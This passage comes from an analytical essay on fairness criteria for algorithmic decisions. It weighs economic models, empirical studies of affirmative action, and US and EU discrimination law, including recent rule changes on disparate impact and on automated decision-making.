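Economists had already worked out when help of this kind backfires. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, asked whether temporary affirmative action can produce permanent gains. In their model, employers decide which workers to promote. Only workers who have trained, for instance by studying hard at school, can do the better job. Training is harder for some workers than for others, but the range and spread of difficulty are the same in both groups. An employer sees a worker's group and an imperfect test result, but not whether the worker trained.

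A worker trains if

cost of training ≤ value of promotion × (TPR − FPR)

where TPR is the chance of promotion for trained members of the worker's group and FPR is the chance for untrained ones. The employer promotes people with doubtful test results only if enough of their group has trained. In equilibrium, the share of trained workers that the employer expects is also the share that decides to train.

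Coate and Loury work through a version in which workers pass, fail or get an unclear result. Suppose a promotion is worth 100 to a worker, and training costs are spread evenly across workers from 0 to 100. Half of trained workers pass and half get an unclear result. Of untrained workers, 80% fail and 20% get an unclear result. The employer gains 1 from promoting a trained worker and loses 3 from promoting an untrained one.

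The employer expects 80 out of 100 workers in Group A to be trained. The unclear results then come from 40 trained and 4 untrained workers. Promoting all 44 yields a net gain of 40 − 12 = 28, so the employer promotes them. Trained workers are now certain of promotion, while untrained ones have a 20% chance. Training is therefore worth 80 to a worker, and 80 workers train, as the employer expected.

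The employer expects only 50 workers in Group B to be trained. Of the Group B workers with unclear results, 25 are trained and 10 are not. Promoting them all would bring the employer a net loss of 5, so it promotes only those who pass. Training then raises a worker's chance of promotion from 0 to 50%, and 50 workers train, as the employer expected. The employer is also right about the other group, and it promotes 84 people from that group and 25 from Group B, although the two groups started out identical. No single employer can break the pattern, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet.

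Now a regulator requires equal promotion rates, which is demographic parity. If Group B is a small part of the workforce, say a tenth, the employer loses least by leaving Group A's promotions unchanged and promoting 84 people from Group B. It promotes the 50 trained workers, the 10 untrained ones with unclear results, and 24 of the 40 who failed. An untrained worker in Group B now has a 68% chance of promotion. Training raises that chance by only 32 points, so only 32 members of the next cohort train, and the employer has to promote even more people who failed.

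The table compares this process with a case in which a promotion is worth only 50 and the employer loses no more from a wrong promotion than it gains from a right one.

| Trained workers per 100 | Promotion worth 100 | Promotion worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A throughout | 80 | 40 |
| Group B before the rule | 50 | 25 |
| Group B, first cohort under the rule | 32 | 32 |
| Second cohort | 24 | 35 |
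| Third cohort | 21 | 37 |
| Eventually | 20 | 40 |

In the first case, parity holds in every cohort while the stereotype gets worse. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. If the regulator lifted the rule, the employer would go back to promoting 25 people from Group B, so the group's gains depend on keeping the rule. This resembles Lam's dependence, but weak incentives alone produce it, without resentment or a loss of interest in qualifications. In the second case, the stereotype disappears. The regulator could drop the rule after the first cohort, because with 32 trained workers in Group B, the employer already gains by promoting those with unclear results.

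Coate and Loury prove that parity must end the stereotype if raising the standard always lowers the share of workers promoted, even after counting any extra training it encourages. As a rough guide, they expect this condition to hold when the test reveals little about who trained, or when training is a poor investment for the average worker even at its highest reward. The reward can reach 80 in the first case, but in the second it never exceeds 40, while training costs 50 on average.

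The inequality above implies that identical groups will train equally if equalized odds holds for true qualification, because the difference between TPR and FPR is then the same in both groups. Demographic parity lets the employer choose TPR and FPR separately for each group. In the patronizing equilibrium they are 100% and 80% for Group B, and 100% and 20% for Group A. Unawareness would also lead identical groups to train equally here, because the test works equally well for everyone. Coate and Loury acknowledge that colour-blind promotion would end the stereotype, but they set it aside because a regulator can rarely see everything an employer took into account.

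Equal incentives don't close the gap if bad schools have made training harder for Group B. In that case, Coate and Loury find that a modest preference for Group B widens the difference in skill when both groups face low standards and narrows it when both face high ones.

They think it is generally safer to pay disadvantaged workers a bonus for getting the better job than to pay or force employers to promote them. A bonus makes training more attractive, while pressure on employers lowers the standard for promotion. The exception is when employers promote nobody from a group. A bonus can't help workers who have no chance of earning it, so affirmative action seems to be the only option. Loury later argued for "developmental affirmative action", which still targets racial groups but concentrates on building competitive skills.

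### Loans that help and loans that harm

In Coate and Loury's model, people respond to a rule before a decision is made. Decisions also change people afterwards. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) applied this idea to fairness criteria by modeling one round of lending in which the bank's decisions raise or lower each group's average credit score.

Suppose a repaid loan raises a borrower's score by 50 points and a default lowers it by 100. Borrowers with a 70% chance of repaying gain 5 points on average, and those with a 50% chance lose 25. A bank that breaks even at 80% rejects both. If demographic parity makes it lend to the 70% borrowers in Group B, the group's average score rises. If the groups are so far apart that the bank must also lend to many of the 50% borrowers, the average may fall. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* proves that equal selection rates and equal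 true positive rates can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, and its experiments on credit scores from 2003 agree with the theory. Lam's example of a minority borrower who defaults is therefore one of several possible outcomes.

Other early work looked for rules that would do better over time. According to *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution* (2024), Hu and Chen (2018) proposed short-term interventions in the labour market to reach long-term goals, and Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) showed that if a program meets a criterion involving the outcome Y in its training data, it will violate that criterion once deployed. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, constrain the delayed effect directly. Their algorithm keeps the probability of returning a program with an unfair long-term effect below a limit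 the user sets.

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) asked when a fairer policy is also better for the lender. At the break-even point, an extra loan costs the lender nothing today. In the example above, applicants with an 80% chance of repaying would gain 20 points on average from a loan, so they would return as better customers. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if loans at the break-even point make disadvantaged applicants cheaper to serve later than rejection would, a lender who gives fairness too little weight ends up with a policy that is worse for itself and no fairer.

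This holds for a version of fairness that helps the worse-off group and never lowers anyone's acceptance rate. Demographic parity may also lead the lender to reject more people from Group A, in which case the gain for Group B has to outweigh that loss. Accuracy can be a misleading measure of the lender's success. It can rise over time because applicants have become less creditworthy, since very weak applications are easy to reject correctly.

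Valdrighi and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Somerstep and colleagues that such feedback can remove the incompatibility between common fairness metrics. But all these models depend on an assumption about how people respond to decisions. Lenders and courts rarely know how people will respond, and finding out by experiment could mean deciding bail at random.

### California after Proposition 209

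California provides a test of both halves of Lam's prediction. Proposition 209, which voters passed in 1996, ended race-based affirmative action at the state's public universities, starting with the 1998 intake. *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility After California's Proposition 209* (Bleemer, 2021) follows all freshman applicants to the University of California between 1994 and 2002. It compares how outcomes changed for Black, Hispanic and other underrepresented minority applicants with how they changed for white and Asian applicants with similar academic records.

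Under the old preferences, minority applicants to Berkeley in 1994 and 1995 with mid-range grades and test scores were 80 percentage points more likely to get in than others with the same record. After the ban, minority applicants enrolled at less selective colleges. Among those in the bottom quarter academically, the share who earned a bachelor's degree fell by 4.3 percentage points. Minority applicants as a whole earned 5% less a year between the ages of 24 and 34. Hispanic applicants account for this drop, and Bleemer found no evidence of one among Black applicants. He also estimates that UC received about 1,150 fewer Black and Hispanic applications a year, most of them from students it would have admitted.

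These results contradict the mismatch hypothesis, which holds that students admitted with weaker records would do better at a less selective college. The hypothesis resembles Lam's claim that affirmative action can harm the people it selects. Richard Sander, a law professor and leading proponent of the hypothesis, rejected an earlier version of the study. According to The College Fix's *UC study claims affirmative action ban hurt minorities, but won't release data*, he pointed out that minority enrolment at UC was above its 1997 level by 2000 and that the number of minority students earning science and engineering degrees later roughly tripled. He also objected that other researchers couldn't check the results because UC, citing privacy law, had refused to share the data.

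William Kidder replied to Sander in the Civil Rights Project's *Fact Check and Research Synthesis* (2020), arguing that enrolment rose because California had more minority school leavers and UC had more places. Bleemer estimates what would have happened without the ban, and Kidder is right that growing totals don't refute such an estimate. But Sander's complaint about the data is fair, and it matters more because Bleemer was working for UC at the time.

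Arcidiacono and colleagues (2014) offer better evidence for mismatch in *Affirmative action and university fit*. They report that minority graduation rates rose by 4.35 points after the ban, and they attribute 18% of the rise, or about 0.8 points, to a better match between students and campuses. According to Kidder, Bleemer reproduced their estimates and found that the effect faded once he controlled for more characteristics. The two studies may also conflict less than they appear to, because the ban changed who got in, so graduation rates within UC could rise even if fewer UC applicants earned a degree anywhere.

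Two decades of data don't support Lam's prediction that the gap evens out under unawareness in the long term, though they can't strictly refute it because Lam doesn't specify how long that is. Minority students made up 20% of UC freshmen from California's public high schools in 1995 and 15% in 1998. Their share recovered somewhat afterwards but didn't keep pace with their share of the state's high school graduates, which grew from 38% in 1995 to 59% in 2016. JBHE's *The Long-Term Impact of State Affirmative Action Bans on Black Enrollments* (2020) describes a study by Long and Bateman that found the same pattern across the states with bans.

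Antman, Duncan and Lovenheim (2024) compared several states in *The Long-Run Impacts of Banning Affirmative Action in US Higher Education* and found that bans widened racial gaps in degrees and earnings among women. The results for men are mixed. In a summary, *Long run effects of affirmative action bans*, they report some evidence of higher earnings and employment among Black men, which fits the mismatch hypothesis. They expect the recent nationwide ban to have similar effects, with more inequality among women and little change for men.

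All this concerns students who had already applied, while Coate and Loury worry about effort beforehand. Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (2024), in *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital*, studied a court ruling that brought affirmative action back in three states. In Texas, racial gaps in school grades, attendance and college applications narrowed. The preference increased the incentive to invest most for minority students in the top half of the test score distribution, and they improved most. It had probably given them a chance at a selective college that they lacked before, which is quite different from being promoted after failing the test.

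### Federal contractors

Employment gives a more direct test of dependence, because some employers were required to practise affirmative action only temporarily. Executive Order 11246 required firms with sizable US government contracts to make a "good faith" effort to employ minorities in proportion to the qualified local workforce. In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, Miller (2017) used records from 1978 to 2004 to follow workplaces as their firms gained and lost contracts, and compared them with workplaces that never had one. The main sample covers 36,030 workplaces.

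Before the first contract, the Black share of employees at these workplaces followed the same trend as elsewhere. Five years after that contract, the share had risen by about 0.8 percentage points, from an average of roughly 14%. It rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the last contract. If employers or workers had come to depend on the rule, the share should have fallen instead.

An earlier study by Kurtulus found an increase of less than 0.1 points that soon disappeared. Miller argues that such studies understate the effect because they compare current contractors with a group that includes former contractors, whose workforce the rule has already changed.

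Miller's result doesn't show that Coate and Loury's pessimistic case is wrong, because workers decide whether to train based on the whole labour market, which one firm's contract hardly changes. Miller thinks employers learned to screen applicants better, for instance by developing job tests or building relationships with schools, and kept these methods because they were profitable. The evidence is only suggestive, and he can't rule out that employers changed their beliefs about Black workers.

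The effect also seems to have disappeared for later contractors. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022) applied a similar design to data from 2000 to 2014 and found no effect on the employment of any minority group. Even randomly assigned audits made no difference, which suggests weak enforcement.

### From affirmative action to an algorithm

None of these field studies tested a fairness criterion. UC gave minority applicants an advantage without equalizing admission rates, and contractors often missed the goals they set. An algorithm can meet demographic parity exactly, and when the groups' records are far apart, doing so is a stronger intervention than most of those studied. The studies therefore provide better evidence about modest preferences than about strict parity, and no evidence about predictive parity.

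The later effects of a decision on people's lives should carry over from human decisions to algorithmic ones. Earning a degree or repaying a loan helps people, and defaulting hurts them, whether a human or a program made the decision. Effects on incentives carry over only if people know how the program works. School leavers in Texas could hear that universities were considering race again, but few job applicants know what cutoff a screening program applies to their group. But if many employers buy the same program, its rule can affect the whole labour market in a way that no single contractor's hiring did.

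Miller's screening effect is the least likely to carry over by itself. A recruiter under pressure to hire from Group B may look for better ways to recognize talent, but a developer can meet a parity constraint by moving a cutoff without improving the test. Still, selecting more people from Group B produces records of how they perform. A lender that never lends to a group can't learn who would have repaid, so even a temporary parity rule could improve later predictions if someone retrains the program on the new data.

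Coate and Loury's reason for setting aside colour-blind promotion is also weaker when a program makes the decision. A regulator can't observe what an interviewer noticed, but can require a company to store every input and score. The regulator can then check whether equally qualified people from both groups face the same standard, as long as the company has a trustworthy record of who was qualified.

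## How discrimination law chooses between the two explanations

The law limits which rules an employer can use to shrink the gap. US law recognizes two main kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people worse because of race, sex or another protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means applying the same rule to everybody when the rule holds back more members of one group and has no good justification. Lam expects the political right to focus on treatment and the left on impact, which would tie each kind of claim to one explanation of group gaps. The tests courts use only partly fit this scheme.

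### The steps of an impact claim

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law on job discrimination. An applicant who brings an impact claim under Title VII doesn't have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. The applicant must first show that a particular practice, such as a test, selects one group at a substantially lower rate. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the defence succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying another practice that would serve the employer as well with a smaller gap, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

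In 1978, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for the first step, called the *four-fifths rule*. They generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The table applies the rule to the hiring example, with 100 applicants in each group.

| How the employer selects | From A | From B | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
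| Copies the records | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | Fails |
| Equalized odds, imperfect predictor | 56 | 44 | 0.79 | Fails |
| α-disparity test at 0.5 | 55 | 45 | 0.82 | Passes |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | Passes |
| Equal predictive value, extreme case | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | Fails |

The rule is a looser version of demographic parity, and neither depends on who was qualified. The imperfect predictor narrowly fails the rule, but the employer could pass by making the program worse. If its false positive rate rose from 20% to 25% in both groups, it would select 58 people from Group A and 47 from Group B, for a passing ratio of 0.81.

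Courts also ask whether chance could explain the difference. If both groups were equally likely to be selected, a gap as large as 60 versus 40, with 100 applicants in each group, would arise about once in 200 times. Selecting 550 and 450 from groups of 1,000 would pass the four-fifths rule, although chance would almost never produce that gap. Selecting six and four from groups of 100 would fail the rule, with a ratio of 0.67, but chance could easily explain the difference.

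The explanation for the gap starts to matter only at the second step. If the test missed 20 qualified people in Group B, the employer will have trouble showing that it measures what the job requires. But if bad schools caused the gap and the record is accurate, the employer can show that people who pass do better work. The law then lets the employer keep the test unless someone finds a good alternative. An impact claim therefore works much better against measurement bias than against what Hertweck and colleagues call life's bias, even when everyone agrees that the schools were unjust.

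The third step can help people whom bad schools held back. Suppose an employer could identify equally good workers by judging a sample of each applicant's work, and would then select 55 people from Group A and 45 from Group B. An employer who refused to switch to this method could lose the case. Software makes such alternatives easier to find, because a developer can train many models and compare their accuracy and selection rates. The statute doesn't specify how much accuracy or money an employer must give up for a smaller gap, so the search for an alternative can end in the same disagreement about values it was supposed to avoid.

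### Corrections the law forbids

The alternative also can't be a quota. An employer who replaced six selected people from Group A with six rejected people from Group B would equalize the rates, but choosing people by group is disparate treatment. In 1991 Congress specifically banned employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

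The ban makes it hard for a US employer to enforce demographic parity or equalized odds, since both usually require separate cutoffs. It even rules out adding back the points that a skewed test took off Group B's scores, a correction that Lam's right-wing criterion can require. The employer has to fix the questions or use another test instead.

Fairness through unawareness protects an employer from most treatment claims, but not if the employer deliberately uses a proxy such as ZIP code to exclude a group. It is no defence at the first step of an impact claim. Predictive parity has no exact legal equivalent, but the 1978 guidelines use a related idea when they describe a test as unfair to a group if the group's lower scores don't correspond to lower job performance. An employer with evidence that its program's lower scores for a group do correspond to lower job performance would be in a stronger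 position at the second step.

Lam maps his four accusations onto the law as follows:

| Accusation | Policy it targets | US category | EU category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt discrimination | Supremacism | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination |
| Reverse discrimination | Affirmative action | Disparate treatment | Direct discrimination |
| Covert discrimination | Unawareness | Disparate impact | Indirect discrimination |
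| "No" discrimination | Lottery | Disparate impact | Indirect discrimination |

The first two rows match the law well, because Title VII protects white applicants and men from disparate treatment too. The last row doesn't match it, because a lottery selects from every group at the same rate and a claim against it would fail at the first step. Lam himself writes that a lottery cannot cause illegal discrimination.

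The third row has a less obvious problem. Lam describes the business-necessity step as an argument that the data have some causal relationship to merit, but he also assumes that his programs use only direct measures of merit. An employer in his model would therefore always have a defence, even if past discrimination had reduced Group B's merit. Most of what he calls covert discrimination would be lawful unless somebody found a less discriminatory alternative.

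### How judges have explained the gaps

Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* traces the doctrine to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had restricted Black employees to its lowest-paid department. When Title VII took effect, the company opened the other departments but required a high school diploma or satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

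Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for a unanimous court, connected the gap to the inferior education that Black people had received in segregated schools. This external explanation helped persuade the court that a neutral rule could preserve the effects of earlier discrimination. But Burger also wrote that Congress had not guaranteed anyone a job regardless of qualifications. Duke Power lost because employees without diplomas were doing the better jobs satisfactorily and the company had no evidence that its requirements predicted performance. With such evidence, it might have won even if segregated schooling had caused the gap.

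In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the dispute over causes divided the court. New Haven, Connecticut, had given its firefighters written and oral exams for promotion. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, so the Black pass rate was 54% of the white pass rate. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and discarded the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued for disparate treatment.

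The court ruled 5 to 4 for the firefighters. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, described how Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, paid someone to record the textbooks and studied 8 to 13 hours a day. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent starts from the fire department's history. In the early 1970s, Black and Hispanic people made up 30% of the city's population but 3.6% of its firefighters. She also doubted that a multiple-choice test was a good way to find leaders.

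Each justice found a cause that supported their side, but neither cause settled the legal question. Kennedy held that an employer may discard test results because of race only if it has "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. A low pass ratio is not enough, since the test may still be job-related and have no better alternative. Kennedy thought the city lacked such evidence, while Ginsburg thought the test's flaws gave the city good cause to discard the results. Their legal disagreement was therefore largely about the quality of the test, which is easier to study than the moral weight of the city's history.

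The contrast is sharpest in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which the court decided together with a case against the University of North Carolina (UNC). The ruling barred nearly all US colleges from considering race as a factor in its own right in admissions. In her dissent in the UNC case, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson describes racial gaps in health and wealth as "passed down to the present day through the generations". She imagines two applicants from North Carolina. One would be the seventh generation of his family to attend UNC, while the other would be the first, because the university had excluded his ancestors. She argues that ignoring race would mean misjudging what each has achieved.

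Justice Clarence Thomas replied that one can learn little about an individual from statistics about groups, and that what matters is how people confront the barriers they face. This comes close to an internal explanation, but Thomas, who grew up under segregation, was writing about responsibility and did not deny that the barriers exist.

Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion doesn't depend on either view. Roberts accepts that society has discriminated, but denies that this allows a university to prefer applicants by race. He also lets a university consider an applicant's account of how race affected their life, if it ties this to the applicant's own qualities, such as courage. A university may therefore consider an external cause that affected a particular applicant, but may not infer it from the applicant's group. A judge could hold this principle of equal treatment while agreeing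 with Jackson about what caused the gaps.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), which commits the government to eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It requires all agencies to give such cases low priority and to review pending cases and existing court settlements within set deadlines. It also directs the attorney general to look for grounds to challenge state laws.

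Trump justifies the order in the language of internal explanations. He contrasts equal opportunity with a pursuit of results "regardless of individual strengths, effort, or achievement", and objects that impact liability can arise even if everyone has an equal opportunity to succeed. But the order contains no evidence that opportunities are equal or that effort explains any particular gap. Its main argument is that impact liability pushes employers to hire by race, which would be wrong whatever caused the gap.

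That argument has some force, as *Ricci* illustrates, but the order misdescribes the doctrine by referring to a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination when outcomes differ in certain circumstances. An employer can win at the second step, as Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains. The Leadership Conference's *Trump's Executive Order*, from a coalition of civil rights groups, accuses the president of fundamentally misunderstanding the law.

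The order also instructs officials to advise employers on opening jobs to people whether or not they went to college. *Griggs* concerned unnecessary educational requirements, and Taft's *Executive Order 14281* still uses a diploma requirement as its example of disparate impact. The administration shares the concern about such requirements but has given up one of the main ways to challenge them.

In December 2025 Trump signed another order, aimed at state AI laws. It warns that Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce "false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Calling the adjusted results false presupposes that the unadjusted ones are true. This is the What You See Is What You Get assumption, which few official documents adopt so plainly.

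Congress wrote the disparate impact test into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring these claims without the government's help. Regulations are easier to change, and two agencies have changed theirs.

The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which prohibits discrimination by organizations that receive federal money. The change took effect on December 10, 2025, without public comment. One of the deleted paragraphs had required organizations that had discriminated to take affirmative action "to overcome the effects of prior discrimination". Another had allowed affirmative action to overcome "conditions" that limited a group's participation, even if the organization had not discriminated. Both paragraphs openly relied on an external explanation.

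The department's reasons for deleting its impact rules are mostly legal. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court read Title VI as prohibiting only intentional discrimination, and held that private individuals couldn't sue under those rules. The department argues that a regulation can't prohibit what the statute permits, and that the risk of liability pushes organizations towards racial balancing. It doesn't claim that group gaps reflect effort, although it repeats the executive order's praise of a colour-blind society.

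The practical effect may be modest, since the department describes its enforcement of the impact rules after 2001 as "minimal and sporadic". It still expects funding recipients to have racial data available, and accepts that unequal outcomes can help to prove intent. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes a tension with the attorney general's July 2025 guidance, which recommended that recipients evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. Recipients therefore still need to examine their effects on racial groups, though unequal outcomes alone no longer make them liable under the department's rules.

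The change in lending is larger. Since 1977, federal rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had recognized an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule stating that the act does not authorize claims based on that test. The rule took effect on July 21, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

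The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues from the act's wording that it does not allow impact claims. The Supreme Court has allowed such claims under laws whose text refers to the consequences of an action as well as the mindset behind it. The credit act only forbids lenders to "discriminate" on the basis of race, sex and other characteristics, and the CFPB finds no reference to effects there. Opponents rely on the act's history, citing a 1976 Senate report that left courts and agencies free to look at the effects of a lender's practices and named *Griggs* as a guide.

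The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Many commenters objected that women and minorities still face structural barriers to credit. The CFPB answered that "policy cannot override the law", in effect declining to discuss what causes the gaps. It also worried that disparate-impact liability leads lenders to consider race when they design their policies.

The same rule restricts special purpose credit programs, which let lenders design loans for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. Previously, a for-profit lender could limit such a program to members of one racial group, for example. The new rule limits both the main legal challenge to unequal results in lending and a form of affirmative action that Congress had expressly permitted.

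Two lawsuits now challenge the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts filed the second on October 29, 2026. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, presents the plaintiffs' case and defends the old rules as a remedy for historical and present discrimination. He reports that the gap in homeownership between Black and white Americans was 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960, but this is compatible with many explanations. He also reports that lenders reject applicants of colour more often at the same credit score and income. This is better evidence of present discrimination, though lenders may know things about applicants that the comparison leaves out.

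Whatever happens in court, mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015, and states can also impose their own rules. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes a suit in which lenders argue that the state's rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. New Haven faced the same conflict when it discarded its exam results.

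### State and city rules on automated decisions

Colorado passed the most ambitious state law in 2024. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes its aim as protecting consumers from algorithmic discrimination, which the law defined to include unlawful differences in impact as well as in treatment. The law also exempted programs that widened an applicant pool to increase diversity or "redress historical discrimination", so it allowed past discrimination to justify a present remedy.

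The law never took effect. Colorado repealed and replaced it on May 14, 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 summarizes its main duties in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (2026). Companies that use automated technology in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters must notify people beforehand. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, they must explain the decision and the technology's part in it. People can correct wrong data and ask for a meaningful human review.

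These duties don't rely on either explanation of group gaps. They can help an applicant whose record contains a mistake, but applicants see only their own decision, so they can't tell that the program selects 60 people from one group and 40 from another. Claims about such a gap fall under the state's existing discrimination law. If a program causes unlawful discrimination, the new law divides liability between its developer and the company using it according to fault. Individuals can't sue under the new law, so enforcement depends on the attorney general.

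The details are still unsettled. The attorney general's office published interim draft rules on October 6, 2026, and held a hearing on October 26. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that companies have too little time to prepare. It quotes the office's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and complains that the promise wouldn't bind the office later. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended because the AI company xAI sued over the earlier law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written in late November, still treats January 1 as the deadline for companies.

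In Texas, by contrast, the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that a disparate impact is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate that intent. An employer who copies the 60/40 record would not be liable under this law unless other evidence showed discriminatory intent. The law suits people with an internal explanation, but its text doesn't give one. Someone who believes that bad schools caused the gap could still think that only deliberate discrimination should be punishable.

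Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a rule that employers who rely heavily on automated tools for hiring or promotion must get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, racial group and combination of the two, then divides it by the highest group's rate. The employer in the example would publish ratios of 1.00 and 0.67. The city doesn't require it to reach 0.80, explain the gap or change the program. Both sides can cite these ratios, but the ratios don't show whether the test rejected anyone who could have done the job.

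California has gone furthest in applying ordinary discrimination law to hiring programs. Regulations that took effect in October 2025 clarify that employers may be liable if an automated system discriminates, including through disparate impact. Whether an employer tested for bias, and what it did about the results, is also relevant to a claim or defence. An employer who discovers the 0.67 ratio therefore has a reason to check its hiring test or look for another one, so these rules fit an external explanation better than the Texas law does. But they don't rest on the assumption that groups are equally qualified, since an employer can still justify its test. Separate California privacy regulations on automated decisions begin to apply on January 1, 2027.

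### Bias-preserving metrics and European law

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination much as US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Under the 2000 directive on race, a neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directive has no four-fifths rule, so judges decide case by case what counts as a particular disadvantage.

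The directive also lets member states adopt measures to "prevent or compensate for disadvantages" linked to race or ethnic origin. That wording allows for an external explanation and gives governments more freedom than Roberts gave US colleges. But that freedom is limited, as the EU's Court of Justice has ruled against giving women automatic priority over equally qualified men when employers can't consider individual circumstances.

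Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), ask which fairness criteria suit discrimination law. They call a metric *bias-preserving* if a program that reproduced the historical records perfectly would always satisfy it. Equalized odds is an example. A *bias-transforming* metric, such as demographic parity, doesn't use the records as its standard, so a program that reproduced them perfectly can fail it.

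Wachter and her colleagues argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, meaning it should help remove inherited disadvantages as well as ensure that people get the same treatment. They conclude that anyone who uses a bias-preserving metric in important decisions should have to justify it. The distinction is useful because it exposes an assumption that equal error rates can hide. But the term "bias-preserving" assumes that the record is biased, which someone who thinks Group A studied harder would deny.

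The metric they recommend compares groups within categories that the law considers relevant, such as people with the same education. It has the same weakness as controlling for schooling in a regression. If a court accepts schooling as a legitimate category, the comparison leaves out any part of the gap caused by discrimination in schools. The metric gives judges better evidence, but they still have to decide which causes an employer may rely on.

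The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for developers of high-risk systems, which include most programs for hiring and assessing people's credit. Developers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Where strictly necessary, they may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias. A company that relied on unawareness alone could not easily find and correct bias, because it would not know whose results to compare. The act also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will bias later inputs.

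In the act's introductory recitals, which explain its purposes, EU lawmakers warn that programs for hiring and lending may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. This is the clearest use of an external explanation in current law. The binding articles are more neutral. They don't name a fairness criterion or require equal selection rates, and they define the biases that matter partly by referring to discrimination law. If bad schools caused the 60/40 gap, a developer could document the problem, and an employer could still argue that its test was an appropriate and necessary way to find people who can do the job.

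These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. It also proposed letting more companies process sensitive data to correct bias. The older directives don't depend on this timetable, so an applicant who suspects a program of indirect discrimination can already sue under the national laws that implement them.

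## How a policymaker can choose when the cause is disputed

Where the law doesn't specify a fairness criterion, an official usually has to choose one before anyone has settled what caused the gap between groups. More data may not be enough, because, as *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) points out, the people involved often have conflicting goals. The official can declare an assumption, work through a decision tree, consult the public, or correct for part of the gap.

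### Declared assumptions and decision trees

Friedler and colleagues want designers to state their assumptions about the records. IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), a free toolkit for measuring and reducing bias, helps its users do this. *AI Fairness* (Mahoney, Varshney and Hind, 2020) introduces those users to two such assumptions, We're All Equal and What You See Is What You Get, using SAT scores as the example.

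A declared assumption is easier to challenge than a metric presented without one. If an employer writes "we assume that our test is accurate", someone can check the test. But declaring an assumption may not settle which criterion to use. *Starting to think about AI Fairness* (Keydana, 2021) lists both equal error rates and predictive parity under the assumption What You See Is What You Get, although the two conflict when base rates differ. It also calls these two criteria libertarian and calls demographic parity egalitarian, much as Lam does. Hoda Heidari and colleagues had instead linked predictive parity to luck egalitarianism, so specialists disagree about which political view a metric expresses.

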